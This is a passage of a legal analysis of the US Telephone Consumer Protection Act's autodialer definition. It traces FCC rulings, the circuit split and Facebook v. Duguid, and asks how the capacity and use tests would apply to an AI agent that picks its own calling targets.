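# Defining autonomy in law when the system, not the operator, selects its targets: what the autodialer cases teach about AI agents

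## The autodialer law and six systems to test it on

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), a United States federal law, restricts automated calls and text messages. Its best-known provision bars callers from using an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call a cell phone unless the person being called has agreed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules, and anyone who receives an illegal call can sue.

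A law against automatic calling needs a definition of "automatic". Congress based its definition on the number generators of the time, and by 2021 it was unclear how that definition applied to newer technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* noted. Part of the difficulty is that a phone call results from a series of decisions, and over the years machines took over some of them while people kept making others. AI agents raise the same difficulty. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. If a business tells an agent to find likely customers and call them, the agent chooses whom to contact, and the business may learn the names only afterwards or never.

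### The machines of 1991

According to the findings Congress attached to the act, codified as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, more than 300,000 solicitors were calling more than 18 million Americans every day, and telemarketing sales had reached $435 billion in 1990, over four times the 1984 figure. More than half the states already restricted telemarketing, but telemarketers evaded those laws by calling across state lines. Congress found that people considered automated calls to their homes a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of the caller or the message. It also found that sales calls put public safety at risk when they tied up emergency or medical lines.

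Some dialers put emergency lines at risk because of how they got their numbers. A machine with a random number generator dialed made-up numbers, which could belong to a fire station as easily as to a household. A machine with a sequential generator counted upward through consecutive numbers. Hospitals and large offices often held a run of consecutive numbers, so the machine could tie up every line they had. The Supreme Court cited both dangers in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the leading decision on autodialers, as the reasons Congress thought the technology harmful. Cell phones and pagers were similarly vulnerable because carriers were assigning them large blocks of consecutive numbers. Thomas Stroup, who headed a trade group for those carriers, described the effects at a congressional hearing that the National Law Review has revisited.

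The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioner* (2020), filed in the Facebook case, sorts several patents from the period into two groups. Some machines generated a number and dialed it at once, while others stored the numbers they generated to dial later. The random generator in one patent, issued in 1988, could also select a number from an existing list and put it in a file for later dialing, according to the *Motion for Leave to File Brief* (2022) from PACE, a trade association for telemarketers and call centers. Selecting at random kept dialers from sending a stream of calls to one company's switchboard, according to Karl Koster, a lawyer at the dialer company Noble Systems, whose account is summarized in TransNexus' *What's an autodialer?* In his account, dialers of about 1990 typically read a pool of numbers into memory and picked the next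 one at random. When only a few numbers remained, the random picker kept landing on ones it had already used, so the software switched to going through the rest in order.

PACE and Noble Systems supported Facebook, and the history they gave suited its case. For the other side, Schulzrinne (2020), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Dr. Henning Schulzrinne*, pointed out that machines for dialing a stored list, meaning a set of numbers loaded in from outside, go back to the 1960s. A 1966 patent describes a device that called a series of pre-chosen numbers and played each one a recorded message. Schulzrinne, a computer scientist and former chief technology officer of the FCC, also quoted a witness who told a Senate hearing in 1991 that 30 to 40 percent of national telemarketing firms were using autodialers, and he argued that these firms routinely used them on bought lists. The two sides largely agree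 on the engineering, since both sorts of machine existed in 1991. They disagreed about which sort Congress had meant to cover, and that question later split the courts over stored lists.

### What the statute forbids

Equipment must satisfy both parts of the definition. Part (A) requires the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", with a comma before "using". Part (B) requires the capacity "to dial such numbers".

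Using such equipment is legal in itself, but the U.S. Code prohibits using it to call emergency numbers, patients' rooms in hospitals and homes for the elderly, cell phones, pagers, and any service where the recipient pays for the call. The ban also covers calls to those lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Because the statute joins the two with "or", a recorded message can break the law even if no autodialer placed the call. Calls for emergency purposes are exempt, as are calls the recipient has expressly agreed to beforehand. A separate clause forbids using an autodialer in a way that ties up two or more of a business's lines at once. The FCC has counted a text message as a call since 2003, and most of the appeals courts that have considered the question agree, at least for this part of the statute.

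For each illegal call, the recipient can recover $500 or the money the call cost them, whichever is greater, and a court may award up to three times that amount if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. In the Sixth Circuit's *Allan v. Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency* (2020), a student loan servicer had called one borrower 134 times and her co-signer 219 times after both had asked it to stop. At $500 each, the 353 calls come to $176,500, and at $1,500 each, to $529,500. A claim over a single call is worth far less, and the senator who sponsored the law expected consumers to bring such claims in small claims court without a lawyer. Schulzrinne, who favored a broad reading, argued that a definition only an expert inspecting the equipment can apply will keep most $500 claims from being brought, because the recipient hears a voice or silence and cannot see how the machine got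 the number. The same problem arises with any legal test that depends on what happened inside a system.

The FCC publishes its own readings of the statute, but courts no longer have to follow them after a 2025 Supreme Court decision, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*. Each regional federal court of appeals, known as a circuit, binds only the lower courts in its area, so two circuits can take opposite views of the same machine until the Supreme Court decides the matter.

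### Five steps in choosing a target

Before a phone rings, someone or something has made several choices. A roofing company, for example, first sets a goal, such as forty new contracts by the end of the summer. It then sets criteria for whom to approach, such as homeowners in a town that had hail in May, and compiles a list of people who fit, with their phone numbers. Next it picks whom to call and when, so that one household gets a call at ten on Tuesday and the house next door at five past. The fifth step is dialing, the only one an observer would recognize as making a call.

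The statutory definition covers only the later steps. Storing or producing numbers is part of compiling the list or, on some arguments, part of choosing whom to call next, and part (B) covers dialing. Congress did not address who sets the goal or the criteria in the definition, presumably because in 1991 it was hard to imagine anyone but a person doing so.

The step that selects targets, meaning the particular people the system will reach, is not always the same one of the five. When a dialer works through a list to the end, whoever compiled the list selected the targets, and the order affects only the timing. But if the roofing company has hired salespeople for one afternoon and the list would take a week, the picking step determines who gets a call at all. The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *David Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022) built his case on this step. He alleged that a company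 advertising insurance by text had used a sequential number generator to set the order in which its software took numbers from a stored list.

### Six test systems

The table shows who performs each step in six systems, from a 1991 dialer to an AI agent. "Operator" means the person or business, including its employees, that runs the system for its own purposes.

| System | Goal | Criteria | List | Who is next, and when | Dialing |
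|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random dialer of 1991 | Operator | Operator, if anyone | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 2. Predictive dialer | Operator | Operator | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| 3. Click-to-call system | Operator | Operator | Operator | Employee | Machine, after a click |
| 4. Scheduled text campaign | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator sets the time, machine the order | Machine |
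| 5. Alert on an event | Operator | Operator | Users who sign up | Whoever causes the event | Machine |
| 6. AI agent seeking customers | Operator | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The random dialer requires the least input from its operator. A telemarketer might limit it to one area code, but a random number generator then produces the numbers. Nobody has a reason to call any particular number, so the dialer can end up calling a fire station.

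A predictive dialer works through a stored list, using an algorithm to guess when a salesperson will finish one call so that it can time the next. In 2003 the FCC described such machines as a way of getting the most out of call centers. When the algorithm guesses wrong, the person who picks up hears silence or a click. The operator can choose how often to let this happen, and a higher rate keeps the staff busier but produces more dead calls. The FCC blamed predictive dialers for the vast majority of abandoned telemarketing calls, in a passage that Schulzrinne quotes, and reported that some consumers were getting between three and ten hang-ups a day. So a machine's decision about when to dial causes harm of its own, even though a person has chosen every number on the list. The equipment in the student loan case also dialed only from a stored list.

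In a click-to-call system, the software puts a customer's record on the screen, an employee clicks on it, and the computer places one call. The Second Circuit, in an opinion that Schulzrinne also quotes, likened tapping a name in a phone's contacts to typing the ten digits, since the name stands in for the number. That comparison fits an office system less well if the software decides which record comes up next and the employee clicks on whatever appears. The entry in the table is still "Employee", but she is choosing very little.

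A scheduled text campaign also involves a click. The operator writes a message, uploads a list to a platform (the company that supplies the texting service) and sets a time, and the platform's software sends the texts. The Second Circuit distinguished this sort of click from tapping a contact, because pressing "send" tells the program to go through a separate list of hundreds or thousands of people. There may be nobody at the desk when scheduled messages go out.

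The Supreme Court case is an example of the fifth system. Facebook let its users ask for a text whenever someone tried to log in to their account from a new device or browser. Facebook wrote the rule and built the database, users supplied the numbers, and the person attempting the login, possibly a thief, determined which number got a text and when. Noah Duguid received these alerts although he had never had a Facebook account. His number was linked to an account he had not created, and he tried without success to stop the messages. Everyone involved had a sensible purpose, but the system still texted a man nobody had meant to contact.

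In the sixth system, the roofing company only tells its agent to find likely customers and call them. The agent might look up hail reports, decide that the age of a roof is a better guide, or search for people complaining online about leaks. It would then gather phone numbers, rank them and start calling. After twenty calls it might conclude that landlords are more receptive than owner-occupiers and rebuild the list using new criteria, without any employee having seen either the old criteria or the new ones. In this example, the agent sends texts or hands each answered call to a human salesperson, which keeps the question of dialing separate from the ban on artificial voices.

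Of the six systems, only the agent and the random dialer call numbers that no person has chosen or supplied. They differ greatly in other ways. The dialer had no information about the people it called, while the agent may have a good deal, and it is much less likely to call a hospital ward by accident. But the nuisance and intrusion on privacy that Congress recorded in 1991 don't depend on accident, and an unwanted call from an agent that has read about someone's leaking roof may well be more intrusive than a random one.

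The last row of the table also describes only full delegation. An operator can instead give the same agent a stored list and let it choose the order, much like a predictive dialer, or require an employee to approve every call, much like click-to-call. The statute defines a kind of equipment, so it is awkward to apply when the software is identical in all three arrangements and only the instructions and permissions differ.

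## Capacity: what a system can do and what it was used to do

Congress defined an autodialer by its capacity, meaning what the equipment can do, and the definition includes no condition about how the caller used it. Suppose a call center owns a dialer that can either make up numbers or work through a customer list, and the staff only ever use the list. On a literal reading, the dialer is still an autodialer, and a customer who never agreed to its calls can sue even though her number came off the list. According to JD Supra's *FCC Releases New Clarifications Regarding the TCPA*, the Ninth Circuit took this view in a 2009 case, *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster*, holding that a system need not actually generate numbers so long as it could.

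A literal reading of "capacity" makes evasion harder, because a telemarketer can't escape the law by switching a feature off before making calls. It also makes the law depend on what a system could have done but didn't, and the FCC, the courts and the telephone industry argued for most of two decades over how far that should go.

### From the predictive dialer to the rotary phone

In 2003 the FCC decided that predictive dialers were autodialers, although they call from stored lists and the agency acknowledged that their software mainly times calls. It did so because the hardware, "when paired with certain software", could dial numbers at random, in sequence or from a database. The FCC also reasoned that if attaching a list took a machine outside the law, telemarketers could use it to place large numbers of calls to emergency lines. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors,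 later asked the agency to count a predictive dialer as an autodialer only when it actually generated numbers. In 2008 the FCC refused, saying that the group had offered nothing new.

By then phones were turning into computers. PACE and the makers of two messaging apps, Glide and TextMe, asked the FCC to confirm that capacity meant what a system could do at the time of the call, without modification. The FCC refused in an order of July 2015, which it later attached to its *Notice of Multicircuit Petitions for Review* (2015). It ruled that capacity includes a system's "potential functionalities", meaning features that someone could add later through new software. The agency said this had been settled since 2003, because it had already treated predictive dialing hardware as an autodialer before anyone attached the software. That is a strained reading of its earlier words, since "when paired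 with certain software" describes hardware already combined with software at least as naturally as hardware that could be combined with it later.

The FCC had stronger arguments than its appeal to precedent. GroupMe, a group texting company, had pointed out that a caller might not need to write new software, since it could unlock a dormant function. The FCC also worried that if only the functions in use counted, someone would have to prove how a system with many functions had worked on each of many calls. And it feared that a test of present ability would leave little or no modern equipment inside the definition. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai* replied that this last outcome would be a victory, because it would mean telemarketers had abandoned the machines Congress targeted. If the FCC wanted to regulate newer machines, the dissent argued, it should ask Congress for a new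 law.

The FCC accepted that there had to be an outer limit on what counted as an autodialer, or else a handset with a speed dial button would be one. It required "more than a theoretical potential" for modification. Its only example of equipment beyond the limit was a rotary phone, which someone could in theory rebuild into an autodialer, but only by extreme changes. Kelley Drye's *A First Look at the FCC's 2015 TCPA Declaratory Ruling and Order*, a law firm's commentary, pointed out that a calling system could still count merely because its developer could rewrite the code, even if the developer had no intention of doing so. Commissioner O'Rielly, in *Oral Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, compared the FCC's position to the aviation regulator claiming authority over cars and trucks because they could fly with enough work, and offering a skateboard as an example of a vehicle it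 would leave alone.

Pai compared dialing equipment to a football stadium. Lambeau Field in Green Bay seats about 80,000 people, and nobody would say it has the capacity to seat all 104,000 residents of the city just because the owners could build more stands. The FCC answered that a stadium is expensive to enlarge, while anyone with access can often modify dialing equipment remotely. Pai thought this missed the point, since a person asked for the stadium's capacity would give its current number of seats. He is right about ordinary usage, but the FCC's answer is more useful than he allowed, because it shifts the question from whether a machine has a feature to how much work it would take to add one, and for software that may be very little.

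PACE, TextMe and others warned that a broad reading of "capacity" would cover every smartphone able to run an app. The FCC did not deny this in its order. It replied that it had no evidence of anyone suing friends or relatives over ordinary calls, and that it would monitor the issue.

### The smartphone objection

ACA International and others challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. In March 2018 that court set aside the FCC's account of autodialers. Judge Srinivasan, in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*, reasoned in these steps:

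1. Essentially any smartphone can gain the features of an autodialer if its owner installs the right software. Nobody in the case disputed this.
2. According to the FCC, a device's capacity includes features that new software could add.
3. So every smartphone meets the definition of an autodialer, whether or not its owner ever installs such software.
4. The law forbids calling or texting a cell phone with an autodialer without prior consent. According to the FCC, that covers every call from such a device, including calls that make no use of the autodialing features.
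5. So a woman who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts him an invitation to a party has broken federal law, and he can sue her for at least $500.
6. Congress cannot have meant to make nearly every American a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting", so the FCC's reading is unreasonable.

Courts at the time generally upheld an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Srinivasan had to explain why the FCC's reading was unreasonable. He relied on the size of the industry Congress had described in 1991. The FCC's reading would have stretched a law about hundreds of thousands of telemarketers to cover hundreds of millions of people with phones. He compared an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had rejected a definition of disability that covered 160 million people, when Congress had written of 43 million. The FCC's lawyers also argued that the order had never settled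 whether smartphones were autodialers. Srinivasan rejected this because the agency had heard the objection that its reading would cover smartphones, accepted its logic and questioned only whether anyone would sue.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion requires rejecting a premise, and two are open to question. The first is the FCC's claim that capacity includes software nobody has installed, and the second is its claim that the law covers calls made without using the autodialing features. The companies had not challenged the second claim, and Srinivasan said the court was assuming it was correct.

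He also doubted that the companies' preferred phrase, "present ability", would solve much. Everyone would agree that a telephone with a button that puts it into autodialer mode has the capacity to be an autodialer, even before the user presses the button. Any idea of capacity therefore involves some future state and some act that brings it about. In his view, a court should consider how much someone must do to enable the function, from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment, and how many devices the law would cover at each level of effort. He did not say how much effort would put a device outside the law. Perkins Coie, a law firm, noted that the court offered no definition of its own.

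The court's other objection was that the FCC had contradicted itself about what an autodialer must be able to do. In one place the agency tied the definition to dialing random or sequential numbers. Yet it reaffirmed that predictive dialers counted, and explained in a footnote that its earlier rulings had depended on automatic dialing, not on the kinds of numbers the equipment was set up to dial. The agency also contradicted itself on human intervention, meaning whether a person has to act for each call to go out. It described dialing "without human intervention" as a basic function of an autodialer, but three paragraphs later refused PACE's request to say that equipment without that ability is not an autodialer. A company whose system dialed only from lists, and only after an employee's click, could not have told from the order whether its calls required consent. Within weeks, a federal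 court in Nevada relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision to hold that a click-to-call system was not an autodialer, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency's Robocall Ruling* (2018).

### Two repairs

Pai and O'Rielly both dissented in 2015, but they differed on whether the caller must actually use the equipment's autodialing function. Pai objected only to counting features that nobody had installed. He accepted that equipment able to generate numbers at the time of the call is an autodialer even if the caller doesn't use that ability, and said that the 2003 and 2008 rulings had established no more than this. O'Rielly agreed that equipment must have the function when the call goes out. He also argued that the ban itself, which forbids a person to "make any call" using an autodialer, applies only when the caller in fact uses the equipment as an autodialer.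 The FCC answered that anyone who places a call with equipment that has the capacity is "using" an autodialer, whichever features were active.

Both readings fit ordinary English. Someone who opens a bottle with a Swiss Army knife has used the object, but few people would say she used a knife.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, adopted a present-capacity test in *Dominguez v. Yahoo* (2018), a case about text messages that Yahoo sent to announce new emails. As quoted by the law firm Severson, the test requires that a system have the "present capacity to function as an autodialer" by generating random or sequential numbers and dialing them. This answered the smartphone objection in 2018, because a phone without an autodialing app fell outside the definition. But the protection lasts only as long as manufacturers leave the feature out. If they built it in,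 every call from a new phone would again be a possible violation, even though the owners had done nothing differently.

The same court soon considered a function built into ordinary office software. Navient, a student loan company, was trying to reach Matthew Panzarella, a borrower who had fallen behind on his payments and had given his mother and brother as references. Over five months it called the mother's number four times and the brother's fifteen, and at most one call was answered. The two sued on behalf of everyone who had received autodialed calls from Navient about debts they didn't owe. Judge Rendell (2022), in *Elizabeth Panzarella v. Navient Solutions Inc*, wrote that Navient's calling system needed three servers, one of which held the list of numbers in a Microsoft database. The database could generate ten-digit numbers at random or in sequence, but every number stored in it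 came from Navient's own loan accounts.

The trial judge had treated the database as separate from the dialer and found that the dialer alone lacked the required capacity. Rendell and her colleagues rejected this because Congress wrote of dialing "systems", and a system can consist of several devices from different makers. They drew on a part of the FCC's 2015 order that the D.C. Circuit had left in place. It concerned a beauty salon that had hired one company to store its customers' numbers, and that company had hired another to send the texts. Each company argued that its own equipment could do only half of what the definition requires. The FCC held that the combined equipment counts as an autodialer if it has the required capacity as a whole.

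Once the database was part of the equipment, present capacity was a much weaker limit than it had looked in *Dominguez*. Many businesses keep phone numbers in general-purpose databases, and if the ability to generate a random number is enough, their calls to their own customers are autodialed calls. The court did not have to decide whether Navient's system was an autodialer, because it resolved the case on the ban instead of the definition. It confirmed that the definition depends on capacity, and rejected Navient's claim that the Supreme Court had already required actual use in the Facebook case. But it found that the ban applies only to calls that use the autodialing functions. The wording of the ban was unclear, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions Inc* (2022), so the judges relied on its context and legislative history. Goodwin (2022), another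 law firm, quoted the rule that a plaintiff must prove the call itself "employ[ed]" the number generator to produce or store the number dialed. Navient won because it had taken the numbers from its accounts.

The court had adopted O'Rielly's reading seven years later, rejecting the argument in the plaintiffs' letter brief in *Panzarella v Navient* (2022) that equipment with the capacity remains an autodialer even when a caller leaves it unused. The decision mattered to companies because many of them, according to JD Supra, owned equipment that could produce random numbers and had disabled the feature in the hope of avoiding lawsuits, without being sure that this was enough. Duane Morris (2022), a firm that welcomed the decision, wrote that plaintiffs had been suing over "untapped" capacity even when a company had deliberately dialed a number from a stored list. Those suits now fail in the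 Third Circuit, which in 2024 relied on *Panzarella* to reject a case against a county Democratic committee that had called people on a voter list, as Communications Litigation Today's *3rd Circuit Affirms Dismissal of TCPA Case vs. Pa. County Democratic Committee* (2024) reported.

### The AI agent under each test

The random dialer of 1991 is an autodialer on any of these readings. The four systems that take their numbers from operators or users (the predictive dialer, click-to-call, the scheduled campaign and the event alert) could all count as autodialers under the FCC's 2015 order, because someone could add a number generator to them. Under *Dominguez*, the result depends on whether a generator is already installed, perhaps unnoticed in a database. Under *Panzarella*, it depends on where the number dialed in the particular call came from, which for all four systems is normally a stored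 list.

Capacity is almost useless as a dividing line for AI agents. Many agents can write and run short programs, including a one-line program that makes up phone numbers, so they have the present capacity to generate and dial random numbers as soon as they have access to a phone line. The roofing company's agent would have no reason to do this, because it looks for people with leaking roofs. On a capacity reading, the existing definition would still cover that agent, but because of something it never does rather than because software chose the people it calls, which is why anyone might object to the calls.

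Suppose Congress fixed that and defined the regulated equipment as anything with the capacity to select the people it contacts. A general-purpose AI model will call a supplied list or find its own customers, depending on a sentence or two in its instructions. On Srinivasan's scale, changing those instructions is much closer to flipping a switch than to rebuilding the equipment. The operator could temporarily remove the agent's ability to find customers by cutting it off from the web and from every database except the customer list. But if an employee can restore access by ticking a box, a court that counts the telephone with an autodialer button would have little reason to exclude the agent.

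A capacity test would therefore cover practically every deployment of the model, including a dentist's agent that reminds patients of their appointments and a phone assistant asked to text somebody its user met at a party. The smartphone objection applies here too, because any general-purpose model can follow the instruction, just as any phone can run the app. If anything, the objection is stronger for models, since in 2018 the phone's owner first had to install the app.

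A test based on use avoids this by covering an agent only when it has picked the people itself, but applying the test requires finding out what the agent did. In *Panzarella* this was fairly easy. Call logs showed the times and numbers, and the system's layout showed that every number came from the loan accounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Consumer Law Center, which supported the plaintiffs, argued in EPIC's *Elizabeth Panzarella, et al. v. Navient Solutions, Inc* (2022) that whether a dialer uses a number generator is a question of fact that an expert can settle by examining its code. That works for a dialer, whose programmers wrote its rules in advance. An agent may choose its criteria mid-job and change them after twenty calls without any change to its code. The evidence has to come from a record made at the time, showing the instructions in force, any list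 the operator supplied, and the searches that found each number.

The main objection to a use test is that the operator or its platform will hold the record of how the system chose its targets. The FCC raised this problem in 2015, and it is worse with agents. Recipients can't see how they were chosen, as Schulzrinne said of dialers, and an operator who expects a legal challenge can keep no logs or delete them after a month. An operator can also have an agent compile a list on Monday and an ordinary dialer call it on Tuesday, so that the dialer appears to be working from a stored list. The FCC's treatment of the beauty salon suggests that a court can address this last tactic by looking at the whole chain of equipment, not just the part that dialed.

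Cases with missing records are harder, but the difficulty of proving use is a reason for rules about evidence and does not by itself justify holding the dentist liable for a function she never used. Lawmakers could require logs from any business that contacts people through a system able to select targets, and courts could presume that the system selected them when the business can't produce the logs. Capacity would then determine who has to keep records, while liability would still depend on what happened on the call. The rule would burden small businesses unless the platform kept the logs for them, and it would need an exemption for people texting their friends. It would also do little about operators who falsify their logs, though a court can sometimes check a log against the records of the phone company and the websites the agent visited.

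## Random or sequential: the split over stored lists and the Supreme Court's answer

The dispute about capacity was over whether a dialer must already have a certain function or must use it, and it did not settle which function counts. The FCC had contradicted itself on that point in 2015. Judge Srinivasan wrote that the agency might be free to require a number generator or to include machines that only dial lists, but could not do both at once. The FCC had still not chosen by early 2020, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Split Among Federal Appellate Courts on Autodialer Definition Deepens* noted, so judges returned to the sentence Congress wrote in 1991 and disagreed about its grammar.

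The sentence has two verbs, "store" and "produce", which share an object, "telephone numbers to be called". After a comma comes the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". If that phrase belongs to both verbs, an autodialer is equipment that can

- store phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, or
- produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator,

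and can dial them. If the phrase belongs only to "produce", an autodialer is equipment that can

- store phone numbers, or
- produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator,

and can dial them.

Under the narrow reading, in which the number generator requirement applies to both "store" and "produce", a company whose dialer has no number generator can call every cell phone on its customer list without consent. The broad reading requires each customer's consent, because a machine that dials from a stored list counts as an autodialer.

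### A gym's text messages

Jordan Marks joined a Crunch gym in 2012, and over eleven months the gym sent him three text messages. His phone carrier charged him for each one. The gym used a web platform called Textmunication, which collected numbers when an employee typed them in, a customer texted in reply to an advertisement, or a customer filled out an online form. To send a promotion, a Crunch employee selected the recipients, wrote the message and set the date and time, and the platform then sent the texts. This was a scheduled text campaign, the fourth of the six test systems. The trial judge ruled for Crunch because the platform had no number generator and nobody could add one.

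The Ninth Circuit's *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018) reversed that ruling. Marks had argued that a number generator is not a storage device, so the generator phrase could not modify "store". Crunch had pointed to the comma, which separates the phrase from everything before it. Judge Sandra Ikuta observed that both sides had to add words to make their readings work. Marks needed a second copy of "telephone numbers to be called", and Crunch needed to specify that a generator had produced the stored numbers. The panel found the definition ambiguous and used the rest of the act to interpret it.

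Ikuta started from the exception for people who have agreed to be called. A caller can use it only by dialing a list of those people, she reasoned, so Congress must have thought that an autodialer could dial a list. She also pointed to Congress's 2015 exemption for autodialed calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the United States. Debt collectors know whom they are looking for and have no use for random numbers. Congress left the definition of an autodialer unchanged that year, although the FCC had been treating list-dialing machines as autodialers since 2003, and Ikuta took this as approval. The court held that equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer, even if a person has to start it.

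Two more circuits agreed with the Ninth Circuit in 2020. Radames Duran texted a code to a nightclub to get into a party free, and the club kept his number. He then received hundreds of texts over more than a year and a half, according to the complaint summarized in the Second Circuit's *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc.* (2020). The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that, after this decision, defendants could no longer call the Ninth Circuit an outlier among the appeals courts.

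In *Allan v. Penn. Higher Educ. Assistance Agency* (2020), a Sixth Circuit case, a borrower and a co-signer had received 353 calls about a student loan. Judge Karen Nelson Moore wrote out both readings of the definition and conceded that each was flawed. The narrow reading makes "store" redundant, since any number that a generator stores must have come from the same generator. The broad reading leaves "store" without an object until a judge supplies one, and it disregards the usual rule about phrases set off by a comma. Because the definition alone did not settle the question, she relied on the consent exception.

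Moore also feared that exempting lists would let a company evade the law by generating numbers on one device, then moving them to another and dialing from there. That danger is smaller than it looks, because the FCC had already treated the linked equipment of the beauty salon's two suppliers as a single system. Her answer to the worry about smartphones was even weaker. She wrote that the D.C. Circuit had held a device to be an autodialer only when someone uses it as one, but Srinivasan had made no such holding and had assumed the opposite.

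### "Surgery" and the grammarian's pen

The student loan servicer that lost in the Sixth Circuit had won with the same argument six months earlier in the Eleventh, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. That case, *Tabitha Evans v. Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency* (2020), which lawyers usually call *Glasser*, combined two appeals. Evans had received calls about a debt, and Melanie Glasser about vacation properties from a Hilton company.

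Judge Sutton, visiting from the Sixth Circuit, admitted that using a generator to store numbers sounds awkward, but he thought the broad reading was worse. It requires separating "store" from "produce", putting their shared object between them, and inserting a second copy of the object after "produce". To him, this looked more like "surgery" than interpretation, in a passage that Severson quotes. He concluded, as reported in Law360's *Autodialer Ruling Will Reduce TCPA Flood in 11th Circ*, that "in the absence of an ideal option, we pick a better option". He also relied on the fact that the FCC had defined autodialers by their number generators until 2003.

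About three weeks later Judge Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Supreme Court that October, reached the same result in the Seventh Circuit's *Ali Gadelhak v. AT&T Services, Incorporated* (2020). She wrote that the wording of the definition was "enough to make a grammarian throw down her pen". An AT&T tool texted surveys to people who had dealt with its customer service. It sent five, in Spanish, to Ali Gadelhak, who was not an AT&T customer, did not speak Spanish and had put his number on the national do-not-call list. AT&T attributed the texts to a typing error.

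Barrett counted four ways to read the statute. Besides the narrow and broad readings, the generator phrase might describe the phone numbers, so that a machine counts only if the numbers it handles came from a generator. She rejected this reading because a court would have to add the word "generated" to the statute. Judge Nalbandian later defended it in his *Allan* dissent, arguing that the phrase can modify a noun as it stands. In practice, this reading gives nearly the same results as the narrow one. The phrase might instead describe the manner of calling, so that a machine counts if it dials in random or sequential order. That reading could have reached much further, since software that works through a list has to follow some order. Neither side had argued for it, and Barrett rejected it, partly because of the comma. She also noted that "telephone numbers to be called" was a stock phrase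 in state laws and a patent of the 1980s, which suggested to her that Congress had treated it as a unit.

That left the narrow reading, which Barrett called "admittedly imperfect". AT&T tried to give "store" a meaning by pointing out that a random dialer holds each number for an instant before dialing it. She thought this true but strained. She was more impressed by evidence in a filing by Noble Systems, the dialer company, that some machines in 1991 generated numbers and kept them in a file for a significant time. Moore later objected to relying so heavily on one company's comment. Even if the filing was accurate, a machine that stores numbers it has generated also produces them, so "store" adds nothing. Barrett answered that legislators sometimes repeat themselves to be safe.

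She also thought the broad reading had absurd consequences. Every iPhone can store phone numbers and send an automatic reply saying that its owner is driving, so under that reading anyone who texts a person who hasn't agreed to it could owe $500. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported Gadelhak, argued with the National Consumer Law Center that telemarketers could easily get around the law if they could robocall people from a list, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Consumers Can Sue for Automated Texts* (2020).

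The Ninth Circuit's argument that Congress accepted the FCC's reading in 2015 by leaving the definition unchanged is easy to answer. Barrett pointed out that Congress does not necessarily approve of an agency's reading when it fails to amend a definition, and that the D.C. Circuit was already reviewing the FCC's reading that year. The Supreme Court then struck down the exemption for government debts in July 2020 because it favored one kind of speech over others.

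The argument from consent is harder to answer. Sutton suggested that Congress had recorded messages in mind, since the same exception covers calls with an artificial voice. Moore replied that nothing in the wording limits it to them. Barrett, borrowing from a trial court, wrote that a machine could generate numbers and still be instructed to avoid certain ones. That explains how a random dialer might avoid hospitals. To respect consent, though, it would have to skip every number except those of people who had agreed, so it would in effect be dialing from a list.

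A better reply relies on the word "capacity". If the ban covers every call from a machine that has a number generator, a company that uses one only to call its customers still needs their consent, so the consent exception has a purpose even under the narrow reading. A court that follows *Panzarella* can't use this reply, because it applies the ban only to calls that actually use the generator, which leaves hardly any autodialed calls in the Third Circuit for consent to excuse.

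### Login alerts for a man with no account

By the summer of 2020, the Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had adopted the broad reading. The Seventh and Eleventh had adopted the narrow one, and the Third had assumed in *Dominguez* that an autodialer must generate numbers. The same mass text could therefore be illegal in California but legal in Florida. The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the split in Noah Duguid's case against Facebook.

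The login alerts had reached Duguid in 2014. Facebook suggested that his phone company might have given him the old number of a user who had signed up for them. He sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. A federal judge in California dismissed the case after Facebook argued that its texts went to numbers linked to particular accounts. The Ninth Circuit revived it in 2019 by applying *Marks*. In April 2021 all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for eight of them, including Barrett. The Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator, either to store numbers or to produce them.

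Sotomayor began with the series-qualifier canon, the rule that a phrase following a series of parallel nouns or verbs normally applies to all of them. Her example was a teacher who forbids students to complete or check graded homework using homework-help websites, which nobody would take as a ban on doing homework. She added that "store or produce telephone numbers to be called" is a unit, so it would be odd for the generator phrase to modify only half of it, and that the comma before the phrase suggests it modifies the whole unit. Duguid's lawyers had invoked a competing rule, under which a phrase modifies only what comes immediately before it. Sotomayor replied that the generator phrase comes immediately after "telephone numbers to be called", so that rule doesn't connect it to "produce" either.

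She then turned to the harms Congress wanted to prevent, which were calls to emergency lines and blocked office lines. Covering any equipment that stores and dials numbers, she wrote, would take a chainsaw to a problem for which Congress had chosen a scalpel. It would also make virtually every modern cell phone an autodialer and expose its owner to damages for speed dialing.

The smartphone objection is stronger here than it was in the D.C. Circuit, because under the broad reading a phone already stores and dials numbers without an extra app. Limiting the ban to calls that use the relevant function would not help, because calling a friend from a contact list uses that function. Ordinary phones could fall outside the ban only if courts distinguished automatic from manual dialing. Duguid proposed this distinction, but Sotomayor declined in a footnote to draw it.

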